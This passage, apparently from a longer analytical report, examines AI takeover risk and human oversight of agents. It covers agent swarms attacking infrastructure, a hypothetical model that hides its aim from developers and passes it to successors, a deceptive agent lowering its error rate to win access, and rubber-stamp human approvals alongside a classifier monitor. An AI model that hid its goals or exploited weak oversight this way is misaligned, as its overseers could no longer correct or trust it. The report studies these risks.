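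Security experts disagreed within days about whether AI agents could hack the internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that persistent swarms of agents could already do many billions of dollars of damage, because compromising a few widely used software suppliers would affect the whole world. Numa Dhamani of iVerify replied that taking over the entire internet is nearly impossible because its networks and technologies vary so much. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent such plots if they don't have to explain the steps.

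Notch has a point, because Amodei gave few details. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, made the best technical objection. An ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run once it has infected its devices, but a swarm of agents needs models and computing power, a dependence Lee called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the swarm uses a company's model, the company can cut it off. If it uses an openly available model, somebody still has to provide the computers, because a hijacked camera can send traffic to a website but can't run a leading AI model.

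People would have less control over the swarm if it could hijack data centres as well as cameras. It would not have to pay for stolen computing power, and people might find it hard to disconnect the machines without stopping the businesses that use them. In October 2026 Anthropic issued a further warning about such botnets. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes the concern that there would be "no centralised point to shut off". One expert in the same report saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration".

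Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argued that existential risk works as the company's marketing and that slowing the frontier would protect its position. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that talk of apocalypse distracts from data centres and AI weapons. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worried more about people using AI to oppress and kill others. These objections are reasons to want independent evidence and to care about other dangers too, but they don't show that the warning is wrong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, largely agreed with Amodei, but he has similar commercial interests.

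We can't yet tell whether Amodei was right, because the period he named runs from March to September 2027. He was also describing what a swarm might become able to do, so it wouldn't prove him wrong if no swarm did it in that period.

Even if he is right, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be less than the trillion dollars Carlsmith's fourth premise requires, and far less severe than humanity's permanent loss of power in his fifth. Skorburg thinks a catastrophe from AI-assisted cyberattacks, or from unreliable agents connected to weapons and infrastructure, is likely, but he expects society to recover. An agent would need much more skill to rule after such a disaster than to cause it.

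### Power stations, chips and people

An AI system that controlled every computer on Earth would still depend on people to keep the computers running. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Most power stations need fuel deliveries and repair crews, and without them much of the grid would probably fail within days or weeks. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, and ASML depends on thousands of other firms.

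The shortages would take effect at different speeds. If 9% of a data centre's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after about seven years, so a chip shortage would take years to weaken an AI system. A strike by electricity workers could stop it almost immediately. This dependence on electricity workers gives people a strong defence against a sudden takeover, especially one that kills or scatters the workforce.

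But a ruler can depend on people's labour without their consent. Occupying armies have kept power stations running by paying the staff, threatening them, or relying on their reluctance to cut power to hospitals. AI systems might do the same, and some workers might not know who they were working for. Electricity workers also couldn't easily cut power to AI alone if it shared a grid with everyone else. People would keep real bargaining power only if they knew what was happening and could act together.

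The Turn avoids this problem by waiting until robots can do the work. But companies replace their models every few months, so a waiting model would have to hide its aim and pass it to its successors while developers changed the training and looked for signs of deception. A failure at any point could reveal the plan. The robots would also have to mine materials, make chips and repair other robots, which is far more than driving a taxi or working in a warehouse.

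How long AI's dependence on human workers protects against a takeover is mostly up to people. If companies automate mines, factories and power stations because it is cheaper, they will remove that dependence, whether or not any AI system is acting to bring this about.

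## Does competition strip away human checks?

Companies that automate to save money also face pressure from rivals. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, fellow deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned that this pressure could lead people to lose control. They argued that AI systems won't need to plot for influence if people freely hand it over. Once agents work faster and more cheaply than people, companies, governments and armies may have to use them widely and cut back on expensive human checks, or lose to rivals that do. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment relies on the same pressure.

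Timothy B. Lee quoted this passage in Understanding AI and called it a failure of imagination. He pointed out that many organisations could already work much faster with less oversight but choose not to. Software engineers at big banks and health care providers say they could get far more done if their employers were less bureaucratic. But the people who approve decisions can face financial, professional and legal consequences for bad ones, and they know they won't get fired for holding too many meetings. Lee expects AI to lead some of these organisations to take a little more risk, but he doesn't think it will make them abandon human review.

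### What a check costs and what it saves

Lee's argument is about costs and benefits, so an example with invented figures can test it. Suppose an agent proposes a change to a company's software. A review takes a programmer's time and delays the release, but it may catch a serious error. The review pays for itself if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C* + *D*, where *p* is the chance of a serious error, *r* is the share of serious errors the reviewer catches, *L* is the damage such an error would do, *C* is the cost of the reviewer's time and *D* is the cost of the delay.

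| | Game studio | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time (*C*) | $200 | $2,000 |
| Delay (*D*) | $300 | $3,000 |
| Chance of a serious error (*p*) | 2% | 2% |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches (*r*) | 60% | 60% |
| Damage from an error (*L*) | $5,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected damage that review prevents | $60 | $24,000 |
| Net value of review | −$440 | $19,000 |

The studio skips the review and the bank keeps it, as Lee would expect. The bank would keep it even if delay cost seven times as much, but several other changes could make the bank drop it.

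| What changes at the bank | Damage that review prevents | Cost of review | Does review still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster rival raises the cost of delay to $25,000 | $24,000 | $27,000 | No |
| The agent makes a tenth as many errors | $2,400 | $5,000 | No |
| Tired reviewers catch only 10% of errors | $4,000 | $5,000 | No |
| The bank pays for only a fifth of the damage | $4,800 | $5,000 | No |

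Only the faster rival fits the dilemma Bengio and Hinton describe. A better agent would have the same effect on a bank with no competitors, and dropping the review might then be sensible, because the expected damage per change would be $4,000 without review, compared with $16,000 when people reviewed the worse agent's work. But that reasoning assumes the errors are accidents. A deceptive agent waiting for more access would also have a low error rate, so the bank would stop checking it for the same reason.

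If customers or other banks suffer most of the damage, a bank saves money by dropping a human review that is worth having to society. A law that made the bank pay for all the damage would restore its reason to keep the review.

### The boldest adopters

Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict things about individuals, such as whether someone would commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old, which the two took as a sign that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are serious. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most conservative users, and that the most aggressive ones will set the speed.

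Its examples include a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital deciding on it. But a doctor who asks ChatGPT whether a treatment plan has any red flags has added a check. Figures like this show that AI can spread quickly through a cautious profession, but not that the profession has stopped checking its work.

The team's stronger argument is that the users who matter in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armies. A hospital that tests its software for months doesn't slow any of them. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use the technology and can try a new model before anyone else. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

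Some evidence suggests that AI companies delegate far more work to agents than their customers do. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports a study by OpenAI and three universities that compared how much text people generated with Codex, OpenAI's agent, and with ChatGPT. Codex produced 99.8% of the text for OpenAI's employees, 63% for outside organisations and 16.5% for individual users. OpenAI's staff have cheap access and plenty of training, so others may delegate more as access gets cheaper and training spreads. The figures don't measure how carefully people checked the agent's work.

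Lee can be right about banks while *AI 2027* is right about AI companies. Which claim matters more depends on the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an AI company, so caution at banks would not have stopped them. Gradual disempowerment would require most of the economy to stop relying on people, so industries that adopt AI slowly and carefully would offer real protection against it.

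### How much freedom agents get

The most detailed study of how organisations supervise agents gives Lee a good deal of support. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, concentrating on 86 systems already in use or being piloted. Among the systems for which they had an answer, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 74% of systems, people judged whether the results were correct.

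In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had also fixed the order of the agent's steps. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict tests before any change went live.

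These organisations didn't seem to need very fast agents. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and teams said agents that took minutes were still ten times as fast as people. If an agent does an hour's work in six minutes, a company can add a ten-minute check and still finish in about a quarter of the time.

Teams limited their agents mainly because the agents were unreliable, so they might remove the limits once the agents improve. Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a deliberate design choice, but a survey from one period can't show whether it will. The survey ended in November 2025, before the much more capable agents of 2026, and drew heavily on the researchers' professional contacts. The researchers warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

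Other products already act with less supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found six, all business platforms, that could respond to an event such as a new email without a person involved during the task. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them.

People also give agents more freedom as they get used to them. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble, which seems plausible.

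The same study estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's service for developers, and that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. People were involved in 67% of actions in the most complex work, compared with 87% in the simplest. Claude made these classifications without information on whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later.

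### Approvals that nobody reads

A person can approve every action and still exercise very little control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

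Anthropic gave the same commands to an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of them. In August 2026 the company began making this classifier the default for many Claude Code users, in place of human approval at each step. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic, which sells the product, also found that business customers who used the automatic mode completed about 25% more code changes. The testers were not risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, this is the "tired reviewers" case from the bank example, and it suggests that some human checks protect so little that losing them hardly matters.

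In Anthropic's figures, the classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding human approval to the classifier would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed than at catching dangerous commands in general, so the two checks were far from independent.

Human reviewers did better in a separate experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), but people who had to approve each action still allowed 40% of those that went beyond the agent's task. Among the first 94 participants, rules that users wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did.

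This matters for banks because their staff may approve an agent's proposals as a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that the agent then has more autonomy in practice than the bank's policy gives it. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change a proposal. A bank can also insert proposals that contain a serious mistake, with the action blocked in advance, and see whether anyone notices. A bank that has never run such a test doesn't know what value of *r* to use in its calculation.

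Customers can also bypass a bank's caution by using their own agents. In a survey by the consultancy EY (2026), 11% of respondents said they let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks without stepping in themselves.

But these findings don't apply to every kind of human review. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. A plan gives people something they can judge, and they see far fewer plans than commands. Lee was relying on this kind of review rather than on step-by-step approval.

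### When checking becomes the scarce resource

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) present an economic theory in which the cost of having AI do a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and models learn more. The cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. They therefore expect a widening gap between the work agents can do and the work people can afford to check.

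Suppose a company's reviewers can check 1,000 changes a week. At first its agents produce 1,000, but their output doubles every year. After three years they produce 8,000, and the reviewers can check one in eight. The company has to employ eight times as many reviewers, hold back most of the agents' work, or use it unchecked. Competition favours using it unchecked, especially if the mistakes will mainly harm someone else.

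Catalini and colleagues sort work by whether AI can do it cheaply and whether people can afford to check it. Chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread early because people could judge the results in seconds. The dangerous work is what AI does cheaply but people can't afford to check, such as a long project whose faults take years to appear. They argue that each company can be acting rationally when it uses such work unchecked, while hidden problems build up across the economy.

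Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink. Junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, and if agents do that work, fewer people will become experts. Senior staff make the shortage worse when they record what they know and the company uses the records to train AI. The paper warns that using AI to check AI instead may give people false confidence, because both systems may have the same blind spots.

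This argument is theoretical, and its pessimistic conclusion depends on checking continuing to take a lot of effort. Some checks now take much less. Lee expects companies to have agents write far more software tests, and programmers who no longer do routine coding will have more time for review. Anthropic's classifier, another AI check, did much better than people. The theory is more convincing for work whose success can't be judged quickly, where tests can't help much.

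Catalini and colleagues don't think the bad outcome is inevitable. They want the law to make companies pay for the harm their unchecked agents do, and governments to fund tools and reliable data for checking. They also expect firms to insure the results of agents' work. An insurer that had to cover a bank's losses would have a strong reason to find out whether the bank's reviewers were actually checking that work.

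### What an economy might give up

Keeping people in charge could become very expensive if autonomous agents made the economy grow much faster. In the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes people more productive but never fully replaces them. In Agent World, AI can do the work of any employee or researcher, and companies can copy it as often as their computers allow.

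The difference in growth comes mainly from research. In the model, new ideas raise productivity, and the number of new ideas depends on the number of researchers. Tool World's population limits how many researchers it can have, while Agent World can add more by running more copies of its AI agents.

Sytsma ran the model many times with different assumptions. On average, Agent World's economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's and was about 3.6 times as large by 2045. A few extreme runs pull these averages up. The median difference in growth was 2.6 points a year, which would make an economy only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs.

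Even the median is a large incentive, and a country that chose Tool World while others didn't would fall steadily behind. But the model assumes that the safety problems are already solved, so it can't show whether the extra growth is worth the risk. It also doesn't estimate the cost of human checks. In Tool World, AI can never fully replace a worker, which would rule out robotaxis. An economy with millions of bounded agents, in which people reviewed the agents' work where mistakes would be serious, would be somewhere between the two worlds and might get much of the benefit.

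### Stopping short of full autonomy

Some researchers would choose to give up the last part of that benefit. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, all at Hugging Face, describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what a program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, selects tools and decides whether to continue. At the highest, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond any limits that people set in advance.

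They examined how values such as safety, privacy, accuracy and efficiency would be affected as people gave up more control. Some benefits grew with autonomy, because an agent that needs less guidance can help with more things. But the risks to safety, security and privacy also grew, and an early mistake could lead to others before anyone noticed. They found no clear benefit that required full autonomy, and they thought agents that leave people some control offered a better balance of benefits and risks.

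Supporters of full autonomy reply that artificial general intelligence could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that if anyone builds it, people should still keep some control over it. They compare risks and benefits by judgement, without trying to measure either, and much of their argument depends on the phrase "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent that writes and runs new code in a secure sandbox stays within limits, but the same agent would count as fully autonomous if it could get out.

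Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980. Computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The case is also relevant to Bengio and Hinton's dilemma, because the American military kept this human check during a bitter rivalry in which minutes could have mattered. An error could have done so much damage that almost no gain in speed would have justified dropping the check. Armies may not reason the same way about a single drone or a cyberattack, where an error would do much less damage.

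### AI companies that slowed down

In the second half of 2026, the companies with the most to gain from speed started to slow down, or at least said they would. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

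In September, Altman suggested a voluntary pause coordinated with OpenAI's rivals. Within days, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant somewhat less growth. Siegler (2026) noted the next day, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, that the companies had no formal agreement at that point.

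Anthropic then postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until January 2027 at the earliest, and said it would wait longer if the model didn't meet its safety standards by then. *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (Yicai, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped training and testing its strongest model for a time in September, which hurt its competitive position.

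These decisions are evidence against the strongest version of the dilemma, in which no company can slow down, but they have been small so far. If agents' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a six-week delay forgoes about 30% growth. OpenAI had launched Astra by early September, only weeks after announcing its August pause.

Safety may not have been the only motive. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company with that kind of shortage loses less by pausing its training. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* asked whether the companies were making a safety pause or a strategic retreat. They could be doing both, but a pause that suits a company's finances is weak evidence of what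 it will do when safety is expensive.

The companies don't seem to trust voluntary restraint. OpenAI has proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. Dario Amodei wants legislation that includes a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). We would expect such proposals if Bengio and Hinton were right about competitive pressure. In the bank example, a rule requiring every bank to review its changes would bring the cost of delay back down to $3,000, because no rival could gain by skipping the review.

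A company can also slow development without supervising its AI more closely. Anthropic delayed its next model the same autumn it replaced step-by-step human approval in most of its apps. And a company that holds a model back from customers can still use it internally. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, found staff at both companies debating whether to keep their future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Its agents would still write code and do research inside the company.
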